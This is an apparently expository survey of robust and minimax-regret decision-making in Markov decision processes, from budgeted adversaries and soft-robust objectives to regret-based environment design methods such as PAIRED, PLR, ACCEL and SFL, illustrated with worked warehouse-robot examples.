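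The right figure for the robot's chance of getting through depends on why a step might be worse. If small spills make each step worse independently with probability 0.1, the average slip probability is 0.055, and the robot gets through with probability $0.945^{20}\approx 0.32$. The rectangular set's worst case, in which all 20 steps are worse, then has probability $10^{-20}$, so it will almost certainly never happen. But if a leaking roof could wet the whole route, all 20 steps would get worse together, and 0.12 is a realistic worst case.

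### A budget for the adversary

Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, let the environment deviate from the nominal model at most $D$ times, where the designer chooses $D$. With $D=0$ the problem is an ordinary MDP, and with $D$ as large as the number of steps it is an ordinary rectangular robust MDP.

If deviations are independent, the designer can calculate a suitable budget. Let $m$ be the expected number of deviations and $L=\ln(1/\delta)$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the actual number is at most

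$$m+\frac{L}{3}\left(1+\sqrt{1+\frac{18m}{L}}\right).$$

With 20 steps, a 0.1 chance of a spill at each and 95% confidence, the bound allows six deviations. The guaranteed chance of no slip is then 0.26, still more than twice the rectangular figure. The bound is a little loose, since an exact calculation gives four deviations and a guarantee of 0.29. Over 100 steps the bound allows 18 deviations, which is a smaller share of the steps because the fraction with deviations varies less over longer runs.

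The difficulty of the problem depends on when the adversary spends its budget. If it must pick the deviating states in advance, finding the best policy is NP-hard in general, although it takes only polynomial time when the rewards alone are uncertain. If the adversary can decide as the run unfolds, the designer can work backwards from the last step. Let $v_t(s,d)$ be the best guaranteed return from state $s$ at step $t$ with $d$ deviations left, and let

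$$q_t(s,d,a,p)=r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}p(s')\,v_{t+1}(s',d).$$

Then, for $d\ge 1$,

$$v_t(s,d)=\max_a\ \min\left\{q_t(s,d,a,\hat p),\ \min_{p\in\mathcal P_{sa}}q_t(s,d-1,a,p)\right\}.$$

The adversary either keeps the nominal row $\hat p$ or uses one deviation. When $d=0$, it must keep the nominal row. The algorithm stores $D+1$ values for each state and step, so a budget of two roughly triples the computation.

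An adversary is stronger if it can wait to see what the robot does before it acts. Suppose the robot enters one of two aisles with equal probability, each aisle is worth 10 normally and 4 after a deviation, and the budget is one deviation. An adversary that must pick an aisle in advance lowers the expected value to 7, while one that waits to see where the robot goes lowers it to 4, the same as with no limit on deviations. This kind of budget therefore helps only when a run contains more opportunities for harm than the budget allows.

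The guarantee fails if the environment deviates more often than the budget permits. A policy can even take excessive risks after a run of bad luck, because it is computed as if the nominal model were certain once the budget is spent. The agent must also observe each deviation to know how much budget is left, a limitation Grand-Clément stresses. The examples Mannor and colleagues give, a storm on a helicopter route and a market crash, are easy to notice, but a change in slip probability from 0.05 to 0.10 is hard to notice because a slip is only twice as likely on the worse floor.

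One experiment simulates a shop that can stock 20 items. About ten customers arrive on a normal day and 20 on a rush day, and the penalty for turning customers away grows with the square of their number. Planning for a rush every day is expensive because holding 20 items costs 800 a day, compared with 200 for ten. Over 100 days, planning for no rushes and planning for one every day both earned less than planning for up to a suitable number of rushes, such as the expected number. Planning with this limit did about as well as using the true probability of a rush. But a designer who knows the expected number of rushes also knows their average probability, and could have optimized average earnings directly.

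*Robust MDPs with k-rectangular uncertainty* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2016) generalizes the idea. As the agent observes the true probabilities in some states, the possibilities for the remaining states may narrow. An uncertainty set is k-rectangular if, for any group of remaining states, at most $k$ different sets of possibilities can result. An s-rectangular set has $k=1$ because observing one state reveals nothing about the others. A budget of $D$ deviations gives $k=D+1$.

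If two aisles share a skid probability of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, the set of possible values for the second aisle contains either all three or just one of them. That makes four possible sets, so $k=4$. The designer can solve the problem with at most $k$ copies of each state. If the shared probability can be anything between 0.1 and 0.3, no finite $k$ is enough. The method also assumes a finite horizon and an agent that sees the actual transition probabilities, not just the next state. Grand-Clément considers it unclear how to extend the method to infinite horizons.

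### Environments where nothing works

*Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which all policies have the same worst-case return. The agent starts in a state with no reward and tries to reach one with a reward of 1 per step. Action 1 succeeds with probability $\xi$ and action 2 with probability $2\xi$, where $\xi$ is between 0 and 0.5. From the rewarding state, the agent returns to the starting state half the time.

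At $\xi=0$ neither action ever succeeds, so every policy has a worst-case return of 0 and is optimal under the worst-case objective. A robust algorithm could therefore return either action, even though action 2 is better for every other $\xi$. With $\gamma=0.9$, action 2 has a return of 2.47 at $\xi=0.1$, compared with 1.41 for action 1, and 6.21 at $\xi=0.5$, compared with 4.50 for action 1.

Abate and colleagues use dominance to choose among policies that tie for the best worst-case return. One policy strictly dominates another if it does at least as well under every transition kernel in the uncertainty set and better under at least one. They choose a tied policy that no other policy strictly dominates, which preserves the full worst-case guarantee. They prove that such a policy always exists for the s-rectangular sets they study, and their algorithm adds little computation to robust value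 iteration.

But the rule only breaks ties. If no policy could earn anything on ice, Fast, Careful and Timid would all have a minimum of 0. The rule would then eliminate Timid, because Careful does better on dry and damp floors and equally well on ice. It wouldn't decide between Fast and Careful, since each is better on one floor. But if Timid earned even 0.01 on ice, there would be no tie, and Timid would again have the highest minimum.

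### Trading nominal return for protection

A designer can also give nominal performance some weight. Xu and Mannor (2006), in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, maximize

$$(1-w)\,R(\pi,\hat P)+w\,\min_{P\in\mathcal P}R(\pi,P),$$

where $w$ is the weight on the worst case. Instead of asking the designer to pick $w$ in advance, they compute the best policies for every $w$ from 0 to 1, and the designer chooses from the resulting curve.

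When only the rewards are uncertain, this is a series of linear programs whose solution changes at a finite number of values of $w$, so an algorithm can move from one solution to the next. The algorithm could take exponential time in theory but works well in practice. Xu and Mannor tested it on the problem of when to replace a machine that costs more to run as it wears out. The replacement price is known, but the running costs are uncertain.

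| Policy | Nominal cost | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the nominal model | 16.79 | 29.28 |
| Best for the worst case | 18.76 | 25.68 |

Full protection raises the nominal cost by 12% and lowers the worst-case cost by 12%. With randomly drawn running costs, the policies that favoured the nominal model had the lowest average cost but did worse on measures that heavily penalize very high costs.

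Uncertain transitions are harder to handle because the best policy may need memory. In one example, an agent can reach the same state by two routes, then choose between a certain 5 and a gamble worth 8 in the nominal model and 4 in the worst case. One route leads to that state in both models, so if the models are weighted equally, the gamble is better, at $8+4$ against $5+5$. The other route leads there only in the worst case, where the gamble is worth 4, so an agent that arrives that way should take the certain 5.

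The weighted objective also ignores returns in conditions between the nominal model and the worst case. If the nominal warehouse floor is dry, Fast scores $10(1-w)$, Careful $7(1-w)$ and Timid 1. Fast is best when $w<0.9$ and Timid when $w>0.9$. Careful is never best, because the objective ignores returns on damp floors. Choosing Fast also gives up the best available worst-case guarantee, Timid's return of 1.

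### Soft-robust averages

Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik (2020), in *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, use a prior over models to take the intermediate cases into account. They combine the mean return with the CVaR over models, the average return in the worst fraction $\alpha$ of them:

$$(1-w)\,\mathbb E_{P}\left[R(\pi,P)\right]+w\,\text{CVaR}_{\alpha}\left[R(\pi,P)\right].$$

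Other researchers use "soft-robust" for different objectives, including ones that penalize the adversary. At $\alpha=0.2$ and $w=0.5$, Careful scores 5.05 in the warehouse, Fast scores 4 and Timid scores 1. Fast is best when $w$ is below about 0.31, and Careful is best above that. Optimizing this objective is equivalent to optimizing against an adversary that can multiply each model's probability by anything from $1-w$ to $1-w+w/\alpha$, which here is 0.5 to 3. The adversary therefore can't reduce the probability of a dry floor below 0.4.

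The model stays fixed throughout a run, so the adversary cannot switch models between steps. Keeping the model fixed matters even when the agent has no choices to make. Suppose the slip probability is equally likely to be 0 on all 20 steps or 0.10 on all 20 steps. The chance of no slip is then the average of 1 and 0.12, or 0.56. If the designer averages the two models first, every step has a slip probability of 0.05, and the chance of no slip is 0.36.

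Finding the best soft-robust policy is NP-hard. An exact method solves all the sampled models together, using binary variables to force the same action in every model, but it is practical only for small problems. For larger ones, Lobo and colleagues average the models first and let the adversary reweight them separately in each state, which gives a rectangular robust MDP. This approximation brings back some of the caution that the objective was meant to avoid. The soft-robust objective also doesn't guarantee a minimum return in each model, since a good average can offset a bad result in an unlikely one.

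In a pest-control problem with 51 states, the optimal policy for the average model had the highest mean return but a substantial chance of losing over $5,000. A robust policy based on credible sets was safer but had a lower mean. The soft-robust policies offered better combinations of mean return and CVaR than those from the earlier robust methods. In a cancer-treatment simulator, raising $w$ improved CVaR and lowered the mean on the models used for training, as intended. The pattern was less consistent on new models from the same distribution, so a designer can't rely on $w$ to set the balance precisely.

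### A target instead of a radius

Robust satisficing asks the designer for an acceptable return instead of a radius. In its simplest form, it takes a target $\tau$ and looks for the policy with the smallest $k$ such that

$$R(\pi,P)\ \ge\ \tau-k\,\text{dist}(P,\hat P)\quad\text{for every kernel }P.$$

The return must reach the target under the nominal model and may fall short only in proportion to that model's error. Suppose the robot can choose between the sharp turn, worth 8.0 under the nominal model, and a slow route worth 7.2 under every kernel. With a target of 7, the slow route is best because it never falls short. With a target of 7.5, the slow route misses the target even under the nominal model, so the robot must turn sharply. The sharp turn's value falls below the target by at most 4.64 per unit of L1 distance from the nominal model.

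*Robust Satisficing MDPs* (Ruan, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to sequential decisions, with a soft constraint that expected returns reach the target. Its algorithm scaled well compared with a leading commercial solver, and the policies' average and percentile returns were competitive with those of other models. The target can't exceed the best nominal return, and the designer gives up a fixed minimum in exchange for a limit on how quickly performance deteriorates. When a fixed minimum matters most, as with a legal safety limit, an uncertainty set expresses it more directly.

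### Does the fault lie in the set?

Defenders of worst-case policies can reply that the caution is correct if the designer believes every environment in the set is possible. Timid is the right choice if the floor might be icy, the designer can't say how likely that is, and earning nothing would ruin the company. A designer who dislikes this result probably included environments that nobody seriously expects.

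This reply works well for an oversized radius, for unrelated errors that all take their worst values together, and for a model that lets the floor change at every step when the real warehouse floor doesn't. In each case, the uncertainty set or the adversary allows something the designer doesn't believe. But correcting this can take a lot of computation, because realistic links between states often make the problem NP-hard. A designer may knowingly accept a rectangular set that is too large because it is the only one that keeps the problem solvable in practice.

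A worst-case policy can be too cautious even when the uncertainty set is accurate. If a robot's floor really can be icy, removing ice from the set would make it less accurate. The worst-case objective favors a timid policy because it compares raw returns, and returns on ice are low whatever the robot does. Regret corrects for this by comparing each policy's return with that of the best policy for the same floor.

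## Minimax regret

Minimax regret began as a response to the worst-case rule. Abraham Wald had built a theory of statistical decisions around choosing the option with the best worst outcome. In 1951 Leonard Savage proposed judging each option by how far it could fall short of the best option in the same circumstances. Regan and Boutilier (2009) note in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* that Savage suggested this criterion but did not endorse it.

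In an MDP with an uncertain transition kernel, a policy's regret is how much less it earns than the best policy for the actual kernel. That best policy can differ from kernel to kernel, because it is the one a designer who knew the kernel would choose. If the smallest achievable maximum regret is $\delta$, then a policy that achieves it earns at most $\delta$ less than any other policy would, whichever kernel is the actual one.

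### Why ice stops deciding the matter

Regret in an environment is at most the difference between the best and worst returns available there. On ice that difference is 1, and Careful has a regret of 3 on a dry floor, so ice doesn't affect Careful's score.

Rewards that the robot can't affect also cancel out of regret. Suppose a customer pays a bonus of 20 for every icy shift, however the robot drives. The bonus leaves every regret unchanged, but it changes the worst-case choice from Timid to Careful because ice is no longer any policy's worst floor.

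Minimax regret still selects a cautious policy when the alternatives risk large losses. If Fast and Careful would both fall on ice and lose 100, each would have a regret of 101 there, and the designer would install Timid.

The value of information also differs between the two objectives. The best policy with a grip sensor has a minimum return of 1, but Timid guarantees that without a sensor, so the sensor has no value under the worst-case objective. It does have value under minimax regret, because it lowers the largest regret from 3 to 0.

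### The least favourable distribution

The earlier lottery, which installs Fast with probability 3/8 and Careful with probability 5/8, has an expected regret of $\tfrac58\times3=1.875$ on a dry floor, $\tfrac38\times5=1.875$ on a damp one and 1 on ice. To see that no lottery does better, suppose an adversary makes the floor dry with probability 5/8 and damp with probability 3/8. The average regrets are then

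$$\text{Fast: }\tfrac38\times5=1.875,\qquad \text{Careful: }\tfrac58\times3=1.875,\qquad \text{Timid: }\tfrac58\times9+\tfrac38\times4=7.125.$$

Every lottery over the three policies therefore has an average regret of at least 1.875 against this adversary, so its largest regret is also at least 1.875. With finitely many policies and contexts, von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that such a matching pair of lottery and distribution exists.

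Average regret and average return rank policies identically, so the minimax-regret designer acts like an average-case designer who assumes the least favourable distribution, which here puts probability 5/8 on dry, 3/8 on damp and 0 on ice. The least favourable distribution for the worst-case objective puts all the probability on ice.

The distribution alone doesn't determine the policy. Fast and Careful are both best responses to these weights, each with an average return of 6.25, but installing Fast for certain risks a regret of 5. With the lottery, the adversary gains nothing by changing the weights.

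### A new option that changes the choice between old ones

Suppose an engineer discovers Reckless, a milder version of the reckless policy described earlier.

| Policy | Dry | Damp | Icy | Largest regret without Reckless | Largest regret with Reckless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 | **5** |
| Careful | 7 | 5 | 0 | **3** | 8 |
| Timid | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 14 |
| Reckless | 15 | −5 | 0 | – | 10 |

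As before, a designer who must pick a single policy switches from Careful to Fast without installing the new one. The average-case and worst-case objectives can't do this, because they score each policy without reference to the others. (With the original probabilities, the average-case designer would switch to Reckless itself, which averages 11.25.)

Lotteries don't remove the problem. With these numbers, the best lottery uses Reckless with probability 4/9 and Careful with probability 5/9. But if Reckless earned −10 on a damp floor, the best choice would be Fast for certain. The presence of Reckless, which the designer would never use, would then have reduced the probability of Careful from 5/8 to zero.

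One reply is that an MDP's states and actions determine every possible policy, whether or not the engineer has thought of it, so Reckless either was always available or never was. This reply works for exact planning, but less well when a designer trains a handful of neural networks and measures regret against the best of them, because training one more network can change the ranking.

Another reply is that the discovery is relevant because it shows that Careful gives up 8 points on a dry floor rather than 3. This is a good reason to reconsider if the designer will be held responsible for missed opportunities. But if Reckless breaks a safety rule, it is a poor reason, and the designer should exclude such policies from the comparison. The designer therefore has to decide which policies to include in the comparison, as well as which environments.

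### Regret that no policy can avoid

If the robot can't observe its context, some regret is unavoidable, because no single policy is the best on every floor. In the warehouse, this regret is at least 1.875. Memory can lower this minimum. In the earlier example with two fixed kernels, learning from the first coin toss reduces the regret to 0.45, from 2.37 when the robot tosses a coin every time.

When some regret is unavoidable in one environment, minimax regret can fail to rule out policies with avoidable regret in others. Suppose that on some shifts, which the robot can recognize, it must deliver a parcel to one of two unmarked doors, earning 10 points for the right door and 0 for the wrong one. Choosing by coin toss has an expected regret of 5 whichever door is right, and no policy can guarantee less. The largest regret over all shifts is now at least 5, so using Fast on ordinary shifts,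 with a regret of 5, ties with using Careful or the lottery. A hopeless environment affects the worst-case objective in the same way.

Comparing the robot only with other policies that can't see which door is correct wouldn't help, because one of those policies always goes left and another always goes right. The designer can instead break ties by looking at regret on the remaining shifts. Some refinements for neural agents develop this idea. Theoretical guarantees also need adjusting, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend theirs to hidden levels by allowing for the least regret that a fixed policy can achieve.

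### The price of a standard

Finding the best achievable return in every environment takes little compute for a short list of small MDPs, since the designer can solve each one by value iteration. Approximate solutions are often good enough. If every estimated optimum is within $\epsilon$ of the true one, every estimated regret is too, so the policy that minimizes the largest estimated regret has a true largest regret at most $2\epsilon$ above the minimum. An error that is the same in every environment does not change which policy is chosen. For neural agents in complex environments, however, $\epsilon$ is unknown.

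Finding the environment with the largest regret is the harder problem when the uncertainty set is large. Even in a rectangular set, the adversary can no longer treat each state separately, because each choice now affects two policies. Lowering the reward in an aisle reduces the return of the robot's policy, but it also reduces the comparison policy's return if that policy uses the same aisle. Whether this increases regret depends on how often each policy visits the aisle, which depends on the rest of the environment. Xu and Mannor, in *Parametric regret in uncertain Markov decision processes* (2009), proved that finding the minimax regret policy is NP-hard even when only the rewards are uncertain.

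### Uncertain rewards

Regan and Boutilier give an exact method for this case that is practical for small problems. Let $f(s,a)$ be the discounted number of times that a policy is expected to take action $a$ in state $s$. With known dynamics, the policy's return is the sum of $r(s,a)f(s,a)$ over all pairs, which is linear in $f$. The method keeps a list of threats, each consisting of a reward function and a comparison policy, and repeats three steps:

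1. Use a linear program to find the policy with the smallest largest regret against the threats on the list.
2. Search all allowed reward functions and comparison policies for the threat that gives this policy the most regret.
3. Stop if this regret is no greater than the value from step 1. Otherwise, add the new threat to the list.

Step 1 gives a lower bound on the minimax regret and step 2 gives an upper bound, so the designer can stop early with a known limit on the error. Step 2 takes most of the time because it has a binary variable for every state-action pair. Replacing step 2 with a linear program gave errors well under 10% on average in random MDPs.

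Regan and Boutilier used minimax regret to choose questions for a person whose preferences define the rewards. Each question was whether one reward is at least some number. In random MDPs with 50 unknown rewards, they asked about the state-action pairs visited most by the current policy or by the policy that could outperform it by the most. This led to a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average. About two thirds of the original uncertainty about the rewards remained, but it no longer affected the choice of policy. In a larger problem of sharing computing resources between servers, this approach asked about 12% of the 900 rewards, while the matching worst-case approach asked about 68% and reduced regret more slowly.

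### Uncertain dynamics

When transitions are uncertain too, planners usually work with a finite set of sampled MDPs. In *Regret based Robust Solutions for Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, Ahmed, Varakantham and colleagues (2013) use one mixed-integer program to find a policy with low regret across such a set. Because each sample is a complete MDP, the method preserves links between states, such as two aisles with the same flooring. They choose samples whose optimal policies differ as much as possible. On a small grid with a horizon of five steps, 15 samples chosen this way brought the estimated regret within 10% of its value on a test set of 250.

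The program becomes slow as problems grow, so Ahmed and colleagues also propose a substitute that compares each action's immediate reward with the best immediate reward in the same state and adds up the differences. If uncertainties are independent, dynamic programming can minimize the largest total. But the substitute leaves out later rewards. Suppose one action earns 1 and ends the run, while another earns 0 now and 10 on the next step. The substitute penalizes the second action by 1 and the first by nothing, although the first has a true regret of 9. In experiments, Ahmed and colleagues found no correlation between the true regrets of the two methods' policies and could not explain why.

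Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, take the future into account. For a single known MDP without discounting, they show that regret satisfies its own Bellman equation. In terms of rewards,

$$\text{Regret}(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\left[V^*(s)-Q^*(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\text{Regret}(s')\right].$$

Here $V^*(s)$ is the best achievable return from state $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the return from taking action $a$ in $s$ and then acting optimally. Their difference is the loss from that action, and the equation adds up these losses along the run. In the algorithm, an adversary chooses a model at every step to maximize the total.

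Rigter and colleagues originally claimed that this is exact for sa-rectangular sets, but Rigter withdrew the claim in a corrigendum in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. A small example shows the error. The robot can stop at once for 6 points or drive on to a junction, where one aisle always earns 5 and another earns 10 if open and 0 if blocked. A policy that drives on and takes the certain 5 has a regret of 5 if the other aisle is open and 1 if it is blocked. But the algorithm counts a regret of 1 for driving on, as if the aisle were blocked, and then 5 at the junction, as if it were open. The total of 6 is more than the policy's regret in either environment.

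The method remains useful as an approximation. Rigter and colleagues limit the adversary by making it keep the same model for $n$ steps at a time, while the agent commits to a plan for those steps. This gives an upper bound on the policy's true largest regret, and doubling $n$ never makes the best achievable bound worse. However, the computation can grow exponentially with the number of states the agent can reach in $n$ steps, though not with the total number of states.

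The tests covered medical treatment, disaster rescue and an underwater glider facing 12 hourly forecasts of ocean currents. The method generally had lower regret than robust dynamic programming and the short-sighted substitute, and longer plans helped. The full mixed-integer program also did well but failed to solve the medical problems within ten minutes. On new samples, the method kept its advantage in the rescue and medical problems, but the glider results overlapped more. All the tests used linked uncertainties, so the withdrawn claim doesn't affect them.

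### Regret against the current policy

A company that already runs a policy may care more about not doing worse than about approaching an unknown optimum. Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, therefore compare the new policy with a fixed baseline $\pi_B$:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{P\in\mathcal P}\left[R(\pi,P)-R(\pi_B,P)\right].$$

The baseline itself scores 0, so the best policy never does worse than the baseline under any kernel in the set. The designer doesn't have to solve every environment, and adding Reckless to the list can't change how Fast compares with Careful.

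Both policies are evaluated under the same kernel, which makes the comparison less cautious than a common safety test that compares a new policy's worst return with the baseline's best. Suppose the new policy earns 1 more than the baseline on the first step, and both then enter a state that pays either 10 or −10. The safety test compares −9 with 10 and rejects the new policy, even though it earns 1 more than the baseline in both cases.

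But the result depends heavily on the baseline. If the warehouse already runs Timid, every other policy loses a point relative to it on ice, so the robot stays with Timid and gives up 9 points on dry floors.

Randomizing can help here too. In one of Petrik and colleagues' examples, one of two changes gains 1 under the first kernel and nothing under the second, and the other does the reverse. Neither change guarantees an improvement, but choosing between them by coin toss guarantees an expected gain of 0.5.

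Petrik and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard even for sa-rectangular sets, because the same kernel again applies to two policies. Their theorem covers only regret against a fixed baseline, although Rigter's corrigendum cites it for regret in general. If the designer knows the baseline's transitions exactly, the baseline's return is a constant and the problem becomes an ordinary robust MDP. Petrik and colleagues' approximate algorithm assumes this by setting the uncertainty to zero for the baseline's actions. The assumption is reasonable when the data come from years of running the baseline, but any remaining error in those transitions can invalidate the guarantee.

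In a simulated customer-service problem, the approximate algorithm improved on the baseline even with little data, whereas the policy that was optimal for the estimated model could be much worse than the baseline with so little data. The algorithm changed the baseline's actions only where the model was good. It also did best in most cases on a problem of buying and selling stored energy, though that comparison averaged only five runs.

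## Training on environments chosen for high regret

Exact methods for minimax regret require a manageable set of MDPs that a computer can solve, so they do not suit a neural network that must find its way through millions of possible mazes. Unsupervised environment design (UED) replaces the exact calculation with a game in which an adversary keeps choosing the environments, or levels, that the agent trains in. The designer supplies only a simulator with free parameters, such as the positions of the walls in a maze.

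The adversary's goal determines the agent's objective. If the adversary values all levels equally, it may as well pick them at random, which is domain randomization. If it minimizes the agent's return, the result is worst-case training, and the adversary's best move in a maze is to wall off the goal. Dennis and colleagues proposed an adversary that maximizes regret. An unsolvable maze has no regret because even the best policy fails there, so this adversary gains only from levels where the agent could do better.

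### PAIRED and its guarantee

Dennis and colleagues' algorithm, PAIRED, uses a second learning agent, the antagonist, in place of the unknown best policy for each level. The agent that the designer wants to train is the protagonist. Each round has four steps:

1. The adversary sets the free parameters of a level.
2. Both agents run several episodes in it.
3. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
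4. Ordinary reinforcement learning updates train the adversary and the antagonist to raise this estimate and the protagonist to lower it.

If the reward includes a bonus for speed, the adversary does best with the easiest level that the protagonist fails and the antagonist solves. As the protagonist improves, the levels have to get harder.

Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist has a minimax regret policy if two conditions hold. The three players must be in a Nash equilibrium, where none of them can gain by changing its strategy alone, and the adversary and antagonist must also be unable to gain by changing theirs together. Without the second condition, the protagonist is guaranteed only to do at least as well as the antagonist in every level, which means little if both are weak. Suppose, for example, that neither the protagonist nor the antagonist can open doors and the adversary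 never builds any. The antagonist gains nothing by learning to open doors, and the adversary gains nothing by adding them, since both agents would fail. Only a joint change would expose the protagonist's weakness. Training is also not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

A related theorem gives a condition under which a minimax regret policy succeeds in every solvable level. Let successful runs return between $S_{\min}$ and $S_{\max}$, and failed runs between $F_{\min}$ and $F_{\max}$. Suppose some policy succeeds in every solvable level. That policy's regret is at most the larger of the spreads within the two classes, whereas failing in a solvable level has a regret of at least the gap between them, $S_{\min}-F_{\max}$. If the gap is larger than both spreads, a minimax regret policy can't fail in a solvable level. A maze that gives a return of 1 for a fast finish, 0.1 for a slow one and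 0 for failure doesn't meet the condition, because the spread among successes is 0.9 and the gap is only 0.1.

In the original 2020 experiments, PAIRED agents solved 40% of trials in a hand-designed labyrinth and 18% in a harder maze. Agents given worst-case training solved 10% and 0%, and those trained with domain randomization solved none in either.

### Replaying and editing levels

Later methods soon overtook PAIRED by searching for good levels instead of learning to build them. Prioritized level replay (PLR) keeps a buffer of levels with high scores. At each step it does one of two things:

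- It generates a random level, trains the agent on it, scores it, and adds it to the buffer if the score is high enough.
- It draws a level from the buffer, trains the agent on it and updates its score. The draw favours levels with high scores and levels that the agent hasn't played for a long time, whose scores may be out of date.

*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) showed that PLR also fits the theory of UED if it scores levels by regret. Suppose a share $p$ of the training levels maximizes regret, the rest are random, and returns span a range of $B$. At equilibrium, the policy's largest regret is at most $2B(1-p)$ above the lowest that any policy can achieve. With returns between 0 and 1, this bound is 0.2 at $p=0.9$, but at $p=0.5$ it is 1, which every policy meets because regret cannot exceed 1.

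Oddly, the bound suggests that training on less data would be an improvement. Robust PLR still generates and scores random levels, but it updates the policy only on levels drawn from the buffer, so $p=1$. In a car-racing game, agents trained with robust PLR drove 20 copies of Formula One tracks significantly better than those trained with ordinary PLR, with half as many updates. In mazes, both versions of PLR did better after 250 million steps than PAIRED had after 3 billion. PAIRED also did badly at car racing. Its adversary found tracks that happened to suit the antagonist, and the protagonist drove poorly even on simple tracks.

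ACCEL, which Parker-Holder and coauthors introduced in 2022, adds editing to robust PLR and starts from simple levels. After the agent trains on a level from the buffer, ACCEL makes a few small changes to high-scoring levels, such as adding or removing a block, and scores the results without training on them. The highest-scoring edited levels enter the buffer and can be edited again. Over many rounds, this can produce complex levels, even ones that a random generator would almost never produce.

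In two-player games, regret also depends on the opponent. The level and the opponent that look hardest when judged separately may not be the hardest pair, so MAESTRO, described in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024), keeps a separate buffer of levels for each past opponent.

### How regret estimates go wrong

PLR and ACCEL have no antagonist, so they estimate regret from the agent's own runs. Let $V(s_t)$ be the critic's prediction of the return from step $t$ onwards, and let $\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$ be the prediction error at that step. Jiang and colleagues use two estimates. The first, positive value loss, adds up the errors from each step to the end of the run:

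$$A_t=\delta_t+\gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1}+(\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2}+\cdots$$

The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how much later errors count. Positive value loss is the average of $\max(A_t,0)$ over the steps of the run. It measures how much better the run went than the critic predicted, and counts disappointments as zero. Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) compares the prediction with $R_{\max}$, the highest return the agent has ever had in that level:

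$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T}\left(R_{\max}-V(s_t)\right).$$

Suppose there are five equally common levels, and in each the agent makes one decision and earns 1 for success or 0 for failure. The critic can't distinguish the levels, so it predicts the correct average, 0.4, for each. In one of the levels, success depends only on a coin toss.

| Level | Success rate | Best possible | True regret | Positive value loss | MaxMC | 1 − success rate |
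|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 1 | 1 | 0 | **0.6** | **0.6** | 0 |
| Half-learned | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | **0.6** | 0.5 |
| Coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | **0.6** | 0.5 |
| Hard but solvable | 0 | 1 | **1** | 0 | −0.4 | **1** |
| Unsolvable | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.4 | **1** |

Positive value loss ranks the mastered level highest, because the agent always does better there than the critic predicts. The hard level, which has the most regret, ties for last. MaxMC can't distinguish the hard level from the unsolvable one until the agent happens to solve the hard one. Ranking by failure rate puts the hard level high, but puts the unsolvable one just as high.

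All three estimates give the coin toss the same score as the half-learned level, although an agent can learn nothing from the coin toss. PAIRED also overestimates regret on this level. If each agent runs it four times, the antagonist's best return will be 1 in, on average, 15 out of 16 batches, so the estimated regret averages 0.44 when the true regret is 0.

A critic that predicted each level's success rate correctly would fix only some of these problems. Both estimates would then score the mastered level 0, but the coin-toss level would still tie with the half-learned level, and the hard level would still score 0.

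### Levels the agent sometimes solves

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested both estimates on a simulated robot that navigates around obstacles with a laser scanner. They collected 2,500 levels on which an agent trained with PLR had success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1. In solvable levels of this kind, regret is roughly 1 minus the success rate, so a good estimate should fall as success rises. MaxMC rose slightly instead. Positive value loss varied so much that many mastered levels scored as high as useful ones. The abstract's claim that the estimates correlate with success rate is rather strong, since the correlation is slight, but the results do show that neither estimate reliably finds levels worth practising. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the problem lies in the critic, which has to predict returns from a very limited view of the level.

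They propose scoring levels by learnability, $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is now the agent's success rate in the level. One reason for the formula is that the agent gets a successful run to learn from with probability $p$, and has $1-p$ left to gain. The score is highest at $p=0.5$ and zero for levels that the agent always or never solves. Their algorithm, Sampling for Learnability (SFL), repeats three steps, here with its default settings:

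1. Generate 5,000 random levels and run the current policy in each for 2,000 steps, without training.
2. Keep the 1,000 levels with the highest learnability.
3. Make 50 updates on batches of 256 levels, half of them from this collection and half new random ones.

To test robustness, Rutherford and colleagues ran each finished policy on 10,000 random solvable levels, then reran it on the levels where it did worst to remove the effect of bad luck. In single-robot navigation, all methods had similar average success rates, but SFL did better on its worst levels than domain randomization, PLR and ACCEL did on theirs. In mazes, most methods tied on the usual hand-designed tests, but SFL again had the best results on the worst levels.

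Another comparison suggests that the earlier methods had trouble because of their regret estimates, not because of regret itself. When Rutherford and colleagues scored levels by failure rate and removed the unsolvable ones in advance, the agent did about as well as one trained with SFL. The same score worked poorly when they left the unsolvable levels in.

Learnability gives the hard but solvable level a score of 0, so an agent could fail there forever without SFL choosing it for practice, and PAIRED's guarantee doesn't apply to SFL. The coin toss gets the maximum score. Rutherford and colleagues limit SFL to deterministic levels with two outcomes and suggest the variance of returns as a possible score for other levels, but variance would also favour levels that are merely random. Testing thousands of levels before each round of training is practical only if the simulator is fast.

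### When the largest regret can't fall

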